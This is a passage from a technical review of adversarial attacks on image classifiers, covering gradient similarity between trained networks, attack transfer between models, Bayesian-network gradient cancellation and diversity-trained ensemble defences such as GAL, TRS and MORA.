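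Training such a linear network is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck in different local minima. Nonlinear networks can settle on different solutions of similar quality, and their many layers can also amplify small differences. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. In either case, the defender faces a tradeoff, because nonlinearity also lets an attack change the gradient's direction without changing the predictions.

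Another option is to replace the raw gradient with a smoother saliency map. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline picture, such as a blank one, to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture, and Woerl and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients. GradCAM uses the gradient at an internal layer, which gives a much coarser map. SHAP estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured. They used a tenth of the validation pictures for Integrated Gradients and only 50 pictures for SmoothGrad.

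| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
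| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |

SmoothGrad modestly increases the similarity between different models' gradients. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, it raises the expected cosine similarity between two models' gradient maps from 0.26 to 0.32, but each map requires many backward passes. Smoothing might also blur any trace an attack leaves.

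GradCAM is the only method with ratios above 1, though part of its advantage may come from its format. GradCAM maps usually contain no negative values, so even two unrelated maps have a positive cosine. The maps are also coarse, with few independent entries, so they could miss a change spread thinly over thousands of pixels. SHAP has the lowest ratios. Woerl and colleagues don't conclude that SHAP is a bad method, because a map that captures one model's behaviour very precisely will also capture that model's quirks.

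### Larger networks agree more

Wang, Siskind and Wang measured gradient cosines for shallow and deep versions of plain convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained 100 networks at each of five widths from 10 to 160, where the width sets the number of filters in the first layer. They also compared individual pairs of networks at more closely spaced widths from 8 to 448.

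Gradients of wider networks pointed in more similar directions. Untrained networks had gradients with cosine similarities close to 0, so the agreement comes from training. The trend also held for different batch sizes, learning rates and optimisers, and for gradients of class probabilities instead of logits. But on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, some cosine similarities had an extra peak at a width of about 10, which the researchers connect with overfitting. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to each other, followed the same trend on CIFAR-10, but their gradients were much more spread out than those of convolutional networks.

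The explanation uses directions only, so differences in gradient length drop out. Scale every gradient to length 1 and call the result u. If u and v come from two independently trained networks of the same kind, then

E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] = ‖E[u]‖².

The average cosine between two networks is therefore the square of a network's average cosine with the mean direction. The "two models" and "full mean" columns above are related in the same way, but here we don't have to assume equal lengths.

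Within each architecture, networks of different widths had almost the same mean gradient direction, with cosines close to 1. Width mainly changes how tightly individual networks' gradients cluster around that direction. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the average pairwise cosines within two groups of networks, the average cosine between a network from one group and a network from the other is about √(ρ₁ρ₂). For example, if small networks have an average pairwise cosine of 0.04 and large ones 0.16, a small and a large network have an average cosine of about 0.08, so a small network's gradient is typically more similar to a large network's than to another small network's.

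This helps a defender who wants to use large networks as the reference, but the benefit is limited. In the example, the small network's cosine with the mean direction is √0.04 = 0.2, and even a larger or better reference can't raise the cosine above that. To get a higher cosine on clean images, the defender has to make the tested model itself less noisy.

The average cosine in the starting-weights experiment was 0.075, well below the 0.16 to 0.26 that the formulas give for the networks of Woerl and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks, pictures and training methods differed, but a defender can't take a baseline from a published table. With a pairwise cosine of 0.075, one model's gradient has an expected cosine of only 0.18 with the average gradient of ten other models. Even the average gradients of two separate ten-model ensembles would have a cosine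 of 0.45.

The cosine averaged over images varied little between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the choice of tested model within a group should have little effect on the average. This standard deviation doesn't measure how much the cosine varies between images, which determines the false-positive rate.

Wang, Siskind and Wang also checked whether the gradients spread evenly around the mean direction. They trained 1,000 convolutional networks. For each of 1,000 pictures, they sorted the networks by their gradient's cosine with the mean and split them into ten equal groups. The mean direction of each group had an average cosine of 0.970 with the overall mean, so deviations mostly cancel within a group, whether its networks are close to the mean or far from it. Deviations along a few preferred directions could also cancel if opposite ones balanced, so the check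 doesn't rule out the structured noise that widens the spread of cosines.

### When the average gradient cancels

Averaging gradients across an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks can remove the signal as well as the noise. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which describes the weights that are plausible before training, and training turns the prior into the posterior. In practice, networks sampled from the posterior form the ensemble that makes the predictions.

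*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti et al., 2020) argues that under idealised conditions the average loss gradient of such an ensemble is exactly zero on almost every natural image. The conditions are unlimited training data, networks with more than enough parameters, training to full convergence, a prior that favours no particular weights, and natural images lying on a smooth surface (the data manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values.

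Carbone and colleagues start with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. If natural pictures filled the whole space, there would be no perpendicular direction, so the gradient would be zero and couldn't guide an attack. For every network with perpendicular gradient v at some picture, there is another with the same outputs on all natural pictures but gradient −v at that one. They construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold but changes the slope in directions off it. Both networks fit the data equally well and have equal prior probability, so they get equal weight in the posterior and their gradients cancel in the average.

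Classifiers B and C from the three-pixel example behave like such a pair. They agree on every picture whose third pixel is 0. Their third weights, 2 and −2, cancel in the average, although each classifier is still sensitive to that pixel.

The argument has two weak points. First, the existence of an opposite for every network doesn't guarantee that the posterior weights the two groups equally. Second, at zero loss, each network's loss gradient would vanish without any averaging, because a smooth loss that can't be negative is at its minimum wherever it reaches zero. Using the gradient of the network's output instead avoids the second problem.

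The 2022 extension, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, does so. It describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves a version for infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors on the weights, the exact posterior, and natural pictures on a flat subspace. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. Its average prediction for a picture x is a weighted sum

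Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i),

where the x_i are the training pictures and the kernel K expresses how closely the outputs for two pictures are related. If K depends on the dot product x · x_i, its slope in a direction v is proportional to v · x_i. When v is perpendicular to the subspace, v · x_i is zero for every training picture, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction. The kernels of wide networks also depend on the length of x, but on the subspace this adds only a term proportional to v · x, which is zero too.

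This proof holds for any number of training images, though with limited data the gradient along the subspace may not be zero. On a curved manifold, the cancellation is approximate at best. The cancellation also applies only to the average gradient. The variance of the perpendicular gradient generally stays above zero, so each sampled network can remain vulnerable.

A two-dimensional regression problem with data on a line shows the effect. For a Bayesian network with 512 hidden neurons, the average gradient had a mean component of 0.013 perpendicular to the line and 1.20 along it. For a single conventionally trained network of the same size, the gradient's mean components were 0.12 and 1.53. Part of this difference comes from comparing an average over many networks with a single network.

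The image experiments are less convincing. Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples close to the true posterior, and variational inference, a faster approximation. The gradient components shrank as more samples were averaged, levelling off near zero at about 100 samples. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the networks trained on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy under PGD.

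In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, however, random changes of the same size did more damage than either FGSM or PGD. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, since an attack with a useful gradient should easily beat random noise. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to the code, where very large logits caused numerical overflow that set the gradient to zero for many samples, and where the softmax function was applied twice. The code also averaged the gradients of the members' losses, which gives a weaker attack than using the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. After corrections, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell to 2.19%.

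Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory for the infinite limit. They also trained their own Bayesian networks and found no significant difference in robustness from ordinary networks, even at smaller perturbation budgets. The 2022 extension still reports an advantage. With a budget of 0.1, PGD failed on 86.4% of MNIST pictures for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and on 33.4% for a conventionally trained one. But its attack again averages the members' loss gradients, which is the weaker option. These experiments give little reason to expect that cancellation protects real networks.

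For the gradient test, cancellation would be a problem even if it did protect them, because it leaves a very short average whose direction is unreliable. The expected cosine between the averages of two separate K-model ensembles is

s² / (s² + 1/K).

With s = 0.59 and ten models in each reference, the cosine between the two references is 0.78. With s = 0.1 it is 0.09, so two equally good references would be nearly perpendicular, and the tested model's cosine with either would be about 0.03 on a clean image. Numerical overflow can produce the same symptom without any real cancellation.

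Ordinary ensembles don't seem to be near this limit on average. As Woerl and colleagues added networks, the length of the mean gradient dropped and then levelled off well above zero. Individual images may still have a very weak shared gradient. A defender can look for such images by splitting the reference models into two halves and comparing the halves' average gradients. With ten models, the expected cosine between the two averages is 0.64 for s = 0.59 and 0.05 for s = 0.1. If the averages point in unrelated directions, the tested model's angle with the full average isn't usable evidence, and the defender needs another way to judge the image.

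## Gradient angles and the spread of attacks from one model to another

Separately trained networks often have gradients that are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, yet an attack built on one network can fool another most of the time. The angle between their gradients determines how much of the effect of a small change to the image carries over from the first network to the second, but it predicts the carryover less well when the attacker can make larger changes. A defender who compares gradients needs to know how closely the angle is related to the spread of attacks, because the defender would use the same angle to detect them.

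### The first-order rule

Suppose an attacker knows model A and wants to fool model B. Let g_A and g_B be the two models' loss gradients for the correct label on a clean picture. With a Euclidean budget of ε, the step that raises A's loss most, to first order, is

δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖.

This step changes B's loss by about δ · g_B, which gives the first-order transfer rule:

ΔJ_B ≈ ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos(g_A, g_B).

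Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this rule and compare the transferred attack with a direct attack on B, which would raise B's loss by ε · ‖g_B‖. The cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose the attack raises A's loss by 2.15, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.1. Suppose also that B's gradient is equally long and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.26, the estimate for two of the ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained. B's loss then rises by only 0.56, and its probability for the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.51, so B still classifies the picture correctly.

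The rule is exact for linear scores. In the three-pixel example, the weight vectors of classifiers A and B each have length √5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. Moving the picture a distance of 0.6 in the direction opposite A's weights lowers A's score by 1.34 and B's by a fifth of that, 0.27, which is why B still scored 0.73.

Whether B's label flips also depends on how close the picture is to B's decision boundary. If a direct attack must move the picture a distance d to flip the label, the rule predicts that an attack along A's gradient must move it about d / cos(g_A, g_B). At a cosine of 0.26, that is 3.8 times as far. An attack can therefore transfer despite a low cosine if the budget is several times larger than a direct attack would need.

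The fraction is calculated slightly differently for FGSM, whose step is ε · sign(g_A). Changes to pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign raise B's loss, and changes to the others lower it. If the pixel values with matching signs account for 63% of the sum of the absolute values of B's gradient entries, the transferred attack achieves 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 of the direct attack's effect.

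### One network with three switches

Adam and colleagues measured both gradient angles and transfer rates on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using MNIST digits. They could insert a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the data it receives, at LeNet's input, after the first convolutional layer and after the second. They built attacks against the network with all three autoencoders switched on, then tested the attacked images on versions with only one or two.

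The attacks transferred better to a network with autoencoders at the input and after the first layer than to one with an autoencoder only at the input. Adam and colleagues had expected extra autoencoders to remove more of the attack. They suspected that gradient directions were responsible, so they computed the cosines between the output gradients of the different versions of the network. The table compares these cosines with the success rates of FGSM, iterative FGSM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change of small Euclidean norm that flips the label.

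| Autoencoders switched on | Cosine with the attacked version | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0.190 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| After layer 2 | 0.219 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| After layers 1 and 2 | 0.249 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Input | 0.648 | 11.7% | 19.3% | 77.5% |
| Input and after layer 1 | 0.728 | 13.1% | 22.3% | 89.2% |
| Input and after layer 2 | 0.773 | 13.3% | 23.1% | 95.9% |
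| All three (the attacked version) | 0.949 | 14.5% | 27.0% | 97.7% |

The attacked version has a cosine of 0.949 with itself instead of 1, presumably because variational autoencoders use random numbers in each pass.

Over the first six rows, the Pearson correlation between cosine and transfer rate is 0.990 for FGSM and 0.997 for the other two attacks. But the six points form two tight clusters, with cosines between 0.19 and 0.25 when the input autoencoder is off and between 0.65 and 0.77 when it is on. They can't support Adam and colleagues' claim that the cosine is "an almost perfect predictor" of transfer. A variable that records only whether the input autoencoder is on would have correlations of 0.990, 0.993 and 0.992 with the three transfer rates, so the exact cosine adds almost no predictive power. Any other property that depends on the input autoencoder would also look like an excellent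 predictor.

The cosine also doesn't determine the transfer rate by itself. At a cosine of 0.648, FGSM transfers in 11.7% of cases and the Carlini–Wagner attack in 77.5%. The rates differ mainly because FGSM rarely fools even the version it was built on.

A second experiment is better evidence because Adam and colleagues controlled the angle. They trained 16 pairs of LeNet networks, eight with a training goal that made the two networks' gradients parallel and eight with one that made them perpendicular. The median transfer rate of iterative FGSM was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. The attack budget was 1.0 under the maximum norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, the attacker could change any pixel to any value, so a tight budget doesn't explain the 17% rate. The extra training goal may also have changed other properties of the networks,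 such as how quickly their gradients change direction.

### Gradient length and model complexity

Demontis and colleagues compared a wider range of models on pictures of the digits 8 and 9. They used linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, with a more complex and a less complex version of each. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 pictures each.

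The gradient alignment metric is the cosine between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, averaged over unaltered test images. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, the perturbations built on each had a higher Pearson correlation. Higher alignment also went with a higher ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack, as the first-order rule suggests. Both relationships were statistically significant, and the main findings held in a second experiment on Android malware.

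Alignment is only a relative measure, because the rule also includes the length of the target's gradient. Within each family of models, the more complex version had longer gradients and was easier to attack. But lengths aren't comparable between families. The more complex logistic classifier had the longest gradients of any model but wasn't the most vulnerable.

The rule also implies that the length of the surrogate's gradient shouldn't affect transfer, since it cancels when the attacker scales the step to the budget. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistent result for targeted attacks that transform the image at each step, for example by rescaling it. Across different transformations, the length of the surrogate's gradient correlated only weakly with transfer.

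A surrogate's complexity also affects how well its attacks transfer. A complex model's loss can have many local maxima whose positions depend on the particular training images, so an attack may reach a maximum that the target's loss doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues measured this instability as the variance of the loss across surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. Attacks from surrogates with lower variance transferred better on average. Attacks from the simpler surrogates transferred about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data.

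Attacks can transfer to a model that has no useful gradient, such as a random forest. A forest's output changes only where a pixel value crosses a threshold, so an attacker can't follow its slope. Attacks made against most of the other models still fooled the forests, even when the perturbations were small. In one tree, a single node separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A detector could compare a forest's predictions with those of other models, but not its gradients.

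### What the bounds guarantee

*TRS* (2021), a paper that also proposes a way of training ensembles, proves a lower and an upper bound on transfer. It counts an attack as transferring if both models classify the clean picture correctly and both assign the attacker's chosen label t to the altered picture x′. For a Euclidean budget ε, the lower bound is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_A + η_B) − [ε(1 + α) + c_A(1 − α)] / (c_B + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_B + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_min).

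The terms are:

- α is the largest probability with which the attack may fail on A, the model it was built on.
- η_A and η_B are the models' error rates on clean pictures.
- S_min is the lowest cosine between the two loss gradients for any picture and any label.
- β, which appears inside c_A and c_B, measures smoothness. Between any two pictures, a model's loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance between them. A small β means a smooth model, and β = 0 means that the gradient never changes.
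- c_A is the largest value over all pictures of [min_y J_A(x′, y) − J_A(x, t) + βε²/2] / ‖∇J_A(x, t)‖. It compares A's lowest loss for any label on the altered picture with its loss for label t on the clean one, and divides by the gradient's length.
- c_B is the smallest value of the same expression for B, with βε²/2 subtracted instead of added.

A higher S_min raises the guaranteed transfer rate, but for real networks the bound is too weak to guarantee any transfer. *TRS* treats c_B as small. If c_B is zero and the attack always fools A, the last term is √(2 − 2S_min). This term reaches 1 when S_min is 0.5, and the other terms can't raise the total above zero. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the gradients are within 60 degrees of each other on every image. In the earlier experiments, the average cosines on clean images were mostly well below 0.5.

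The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_A + ξ_B) / [ℓ_min − εG(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²].

Here ξ_A and ξ_B are the models' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model has for label t on any clean image. G is the largest gradient length, and S_max is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

In this invented example, smoothness affects the bound far more than the angle between the gradients does. If both average losses are 0.05, ℓ_min is 4, εG is 1 and the smoothness term βε² is 0.2, the bound is 5.6% for parallel gradients and 4.8% for perpendicular ones. If βε² is 1.8 instead, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 20%.

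The cosine has so little influence because √((1 + S)/2) is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. An attacker who knows both models can step midway between their gradients. Even if the gradients are perpendicular, this step is 45 degrees from each, so it raises each model's loss by 71% as much as a step of the same length along that model's own gradient.

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends heavily on which models the attacker knows. If the gradients of models A and B are equally long and have a cosine of 0.26, an attacker who knows only A needs, to first order, a perturbation 3.8 times as large as in a direct attack on B. An attacker who knows both models needs one 1.26 times as large to raise both losses as much as a direct attack on each would. For eleven models whose gradients all have pairwise cosines of 0.26, the factor is only 1.75.

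Adam and colleagues found that low transfer between versions of a network gives little protection against an attacker who has access to all of them. They made the autoencoders in LeNet switch on and off at random. Carlini–Wagner images built on the undefended network fooled the switching network in 14.0% of cases, but attacking the switching network directly succeeded in 98.4%.

### Perpendicular gradients that don't stay perpendicular

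Smoothness matters because the cosine between two models' gradients at a clean image describes their losses only near that image. *TRS* illustrates this with two zigzagging decision boundaries that run close together but are perpendicular almost everywhere. An image near one boundary is also near the other, so a small change can move it across both.

A two-pixel example shows the same problem. Near the clean picture (0, 0), suppose A's loss changes by u and B's by v + 2u², where u and v are the first and second pixel values. The gradients at the clean picture are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 and the first-order rule predicts no transfer. But a step of 0.5 along A's gradient raises B's loss by 0.5, as much as a step of the same length along B's own gradient. At the picture altered by A's step, B's gradient is (2, 1) and its cosine with A's gradient is 0.89.

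The attack has made the gradients much more similar, so a detector that looks for low cosines would miss it.

*TRS* tested the argument by training ensembles with a penalty on gradient similarity alone. On MNIST, a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced their accuracy to 0.0%. Adding a penalty that kept the models smooth raised accuracy under the same attack to 93.0%. Smoother models are also harder to attack individually, so the comparison doesn't isolate transfer, but it shows that a low cosine between gradients on training images gives no protection by itself.

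### What the cosine leaves unexplained

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured how well gradient similarity and smoothness predict transfer. They trained surrogates in many ways on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and used them to attack several fixed targets. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over images. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

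The correlation between gradient similarity and transfer ranged from 0.585 to 0.924. On CIFAR-10, it fell as the perturbation budget grew. For attacks on DenseNet121, it was 0.875 at a budget of 4/255, 0.710 at 8/255 and 0.585 at 16/255. Over the same range, the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.418 to 0.701. At the largest budget, similarity alone accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer rates between surrogates, and a linear model using both similarity and smoothness accounts for 77%. On ImageNette, the correlation with similarity fell less or hardly at all.

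The pattern on CIFAR-10 makes sense, because a larger step is more likely to leave the region where the original gradients are accurate.

The table shows results for ResNet18 surrogates and a conventionally trained VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. The transfer rates are for PGD attacks in which any wrong label counts as a success. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

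| How the surrogate was trained | Gradient cosine with VGG16 | Transfer at 4/255 | Transfer at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient's length | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the logit gradients' length | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and penalty on logit gradients | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

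The gradients of the first two surrogates have almost the same cosine similarity with the target's, but their transfer rates at 8/255 differ by 22 percentage points. The penalty made the surrogate smoother without aligning its gradients any better with VGG16's. Even attacks from the conventional surrogate fooled VGG16 in 71.4% of cases, although the average angle between the two models' gradients was about 82 degrees.

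Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoother surrogate models don't always produce attacks that transfer better. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation produced less smooth surrogates than penalising the loss gradient did, but attacks crafted on them transferred better in 11 of 12 comparisons. On ImageNette, they transferred worse in 11 of 12. The conclusion weakens the advice of Demontis and colleagues to choose simple surrogates.

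The surrogate's training data also affects transfer. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures and their labels, reduced the gradient cosine with VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.035. Transfer at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 49.1% with occasional blending and to 27.6% with frequent blending. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that attacks built on vision transformers may transfer poorly because of how developers usually train these models.

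A network can also become a better or worse surrogate as it trains. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks throughout 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and built attacks on them. Iterative FGSM on a fully trained ResNet18 reduced the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet18 to 22.4%, while the same attack on the best partly trained version reduced it to 2.2%.

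Gradient similarity rose sharply after epoch 30, around when transfer improved, but it often stayed high while transfer later got worse. For every architecture except MobileNetV2, the curvature of the surrogate's loss had a local minimum at the epoch with the best transfer. Miller and Vosoughi fitted a regression with similarity, its square, curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture. It explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

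A transferred attack can do more damage than a direct one, although the first-order rule implies that it cannot. Demontis and colleagues observed this when altering training data instead of test images, and they cite earlier work that found the same for altered test inputs. Their explanation is that a smoother surrogate can help the attack get past local maxima where a direct attack on the target would get stuck.

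### Why transferring attacks are hard to detect from gradients

If an attack fools only the tested model, the reference models still predict the correct label, so comparing predictions reveals the attack. The gradient test is most needed when the attack also fools the reference models. By the first-order rule, an attack built on the tested model is most likely to fool them on images where the models' gradients already point in similar directions.

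Suppose the cosines between the tested model's gradients and a reference model's gradients on clean pictures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that an attack transfers whenever the cosine is above 0.30 and leaves the cosine unchanged, as in a linear model with a common label. The attack then transfers on 34% of pictures, and their average cosine is 0.37. A detector that flags low cosines would have an ROC AUC of 0.17 on the transferring attacks, which is worse than guessing. Flagging high cosines instead would catch only 2.9% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, because it would pick out pictures that are easy to attack, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

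This example goes beyond what the experiments show. They compare average cosines with average transfer rates for different pairs of models, so they don't show that the images with the highest cosines are the ones on which attacks transfer. The VGG16 results also show that an attack can succeed without close agreement between the gradients.

Real attacks also change the cosine. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between surrogate and target gradients at each step of an iterative FGSM attack, using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few steps, the gradients became less and less similar. A detector could in principle pick up this drop in similarity. However, some of the drop occurs because the surrogate usually becomes more wrong about the altered image than the target does, and a defender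 can see that difference in the predicted probabilities without computing gradients.

Li and colleagues then designed an attack that weakens the perturbation's effect inside the surrogate while computing the gradient, which keeps the surrogate's predictions closer to the target's. The gradients stayed better aligned, especially after the first 20 steps, and the success rate at step 100 was 4 percentage points higher than with iterative FGSM. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' internal features when they measured whether a surrogate and its targets represented the same pictures as similar. A plain targeted attack quickly reduced this agreement and transferred poorly, while image transformations that preserved more of it improved transfer. An attacker who only wants to fool more models may therefore also weaken the gradient test, without knowing that the defender uses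 it.

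## Ensembles trained so that their gradients diverge

Comparing models reveals little if an attack on one also fools the others. A defender can try to prevent this by training the models with a penalty for input gradients that point in similar directions. To a first-order approximation, an attack that follows one model's gradient then has little effect on the others, so the defender can detect it by comparing the models' predictions.

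Divergent gradients should also make the whole ensemble harder to attack. If an attacker knows eleven models with equally long gradients and the pairwise cosines are 0.26, the first-order estimate of the perturbation needed to attack the ensemble is 1.75 times that for a direct attack on one model. If the gradients are perpendicular, the estimate rises to √11, or about 3.3, times.

### The gradient alignment loss

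In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi start from the most similar pair of members. If g_a is the loss gradient of member a, the coherence of the ensemble at a picture is

coherence = max_(a<b) cos(g_a, g_b).

A maximum is awkward to train against because it isn't smooth, so they replace it with the gradient alignment loss, or GAL:

GAL = log Σ_(a<b) e^(cos(g_a, g_b)).

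The full training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL.

Since cosines can't exceed 1, GAL only loosely approximates the maximum cosine, and in practice it acts much like a penalty on the average. For example, if one of the ten pairs in a five-member ensemble has a cosine of 0.8 and the other nine have cosines of 0, the similar pair gets about 20% of the weight in the penalty's gradient and each of the others gets about 9%.

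The average pairwise cosine c of M gradients can't fall below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.25 for five members. If the gradients are scaled to length 1, their sum has a squared length of M + M(M − 1)c, which can't be negative. GAL is lowest at this limit, where the five scaled gradients cancel exactly. No small change to the picture can then raise all five losses, because any change that raises one must lower another.

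The penalty doesn't work well with ReLU, which has a slope of zero for negative values. The input gradients then contain many zeros, so the products that make up the cosine pass on little training signal. Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values. They also trained on noisy copies of the images, so that the penalty applies to the region around each image.

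The tests used ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and included only transferred attacks. The attacker trained a separate five-model ensemble with the same architecture and attacked its average loss. When each pixel value could be changed by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, the most damaging of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. GAL training lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the limit was raised to 0.09, the GAL ensemble's accuracy under attack dropped to 11.7%.

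Training on adversarial images made against another network helped more than GAL did, giving 65.9% accuracy under the most damaging attack at 0.03. Combining the two methods raised this to 71.3%. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew the ensemble's weights.

### Adding smoothness

*TRS* changes the penalty in two ways. It takes the absolute value of the cosine, because minimising the plain cosine for two models would make their gradients opposite. The models would then respond to the same picture in contradictory ways. With the absolute value, the goal is perpendicular gradients. *TRS* also adds a smoothness term, since perpendicular gradients at the clean picture don't rule out transfer when the gradients turn quickly. For models A and B, the penalty is

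λ_a · |cos(g_A, g_B)| + λ_b · max_(x′) ( ‖∇J_A(x′)‖ + ‖∇J_B(x′)‖ ),

where x′ ranges over all pictures within a set maximum-norm distance of the training picture, and λ_a and λ_b set the weights of the two terms. A short PGD search finds the x′ with the longest gradients. Training then shortens the gradients there, and the penalty is averaged over all pairs of members.

The penalty in *TRS* uses gradient length as a substitute for smoothness. A steep linear model has a long gradient that is the same everywhere, so it is perfectly smooth by the definition in the *TRS* bounds, but it would still be penalised. The reasoning is that shortening gradients throughout a neighbourhood keeps a network's weights small, which also limits how fast its gradients can change. The penalty therefore makes each member harder to attack as well as reducing transfer.

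*TRS* compares several ensembles on CIFAR-10 under attackers who know all the weights. In the table, "cosine and local length" penalises gradient length only at the training image itself. Dverge, a rival method, trains each member on adversarial images made against the other members, without a cosine penalty.

| Training method | FGSM, budget 0.02 | 50-step PGD, budget 0.01 | 50-step PGD, budget 0.02 |
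|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Absolute cosine only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine and local length | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| Dverge | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

The cosine-only ensemble did better than TRS against FGSM, but 50-step PGD with half the budget fooled it on every picture, so a defender who tested only with FGSM would have picked the wrong ensemble. The cosine penalty applies at the clean picture, the only place where FGSM uses the gradient, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can follow it as its direction changes.

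Other training methods have the same aim but use different measures. The gradient diversity rating is a single score for how spread out an ensemble's gradient directions are. Joint gradient phase and magnitude regularization spreads the directions out and balances the gradients' lengths, so that no member contributes much less to robustness than the others. Saliency map diversity trains the members to rely on different pixels, so that an attacker can't target the same important pixels in all of them.

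### Stronger attacks on divergent ensembles

An ensemble may stay accurate under attack only because the attack was poor, though low accuracy does prove that it is vulnerable. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that standard attacks overstate the robustness of ensembles trained for diversity.

These ensemble defences usually average their members' softmax probabilities, which can cause gradient masking when the members are confident.

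The other cause is the divergence itself. If the members' gradients point in conflicting directions, their sum is small or misleading. An attacker who follows the sum is trying to fool every member at once, which is unnecessary. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged logits.

Their attack, also called MORA, changes the weight of each member. Let k_m be the correct class's lead in member m's logits, and k_E its lead in the ensemble's output. Member m's weight is the rate at which k_E changes with k_m, and it drops to zero once the member is wrong. With two classes and averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the member's probability for the correct class. A member at p = 0.6 therefore gets about 24 times the weight of one at p = 0.99.

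MORA sums the members' logits using these weights and divides the sum by the correct class's lead in it. The lead is then always 1, so the softmax can't flatten the gradient however confident the members are. The attack combines the scaled sum with the ensemble's own output, scaled the same way.

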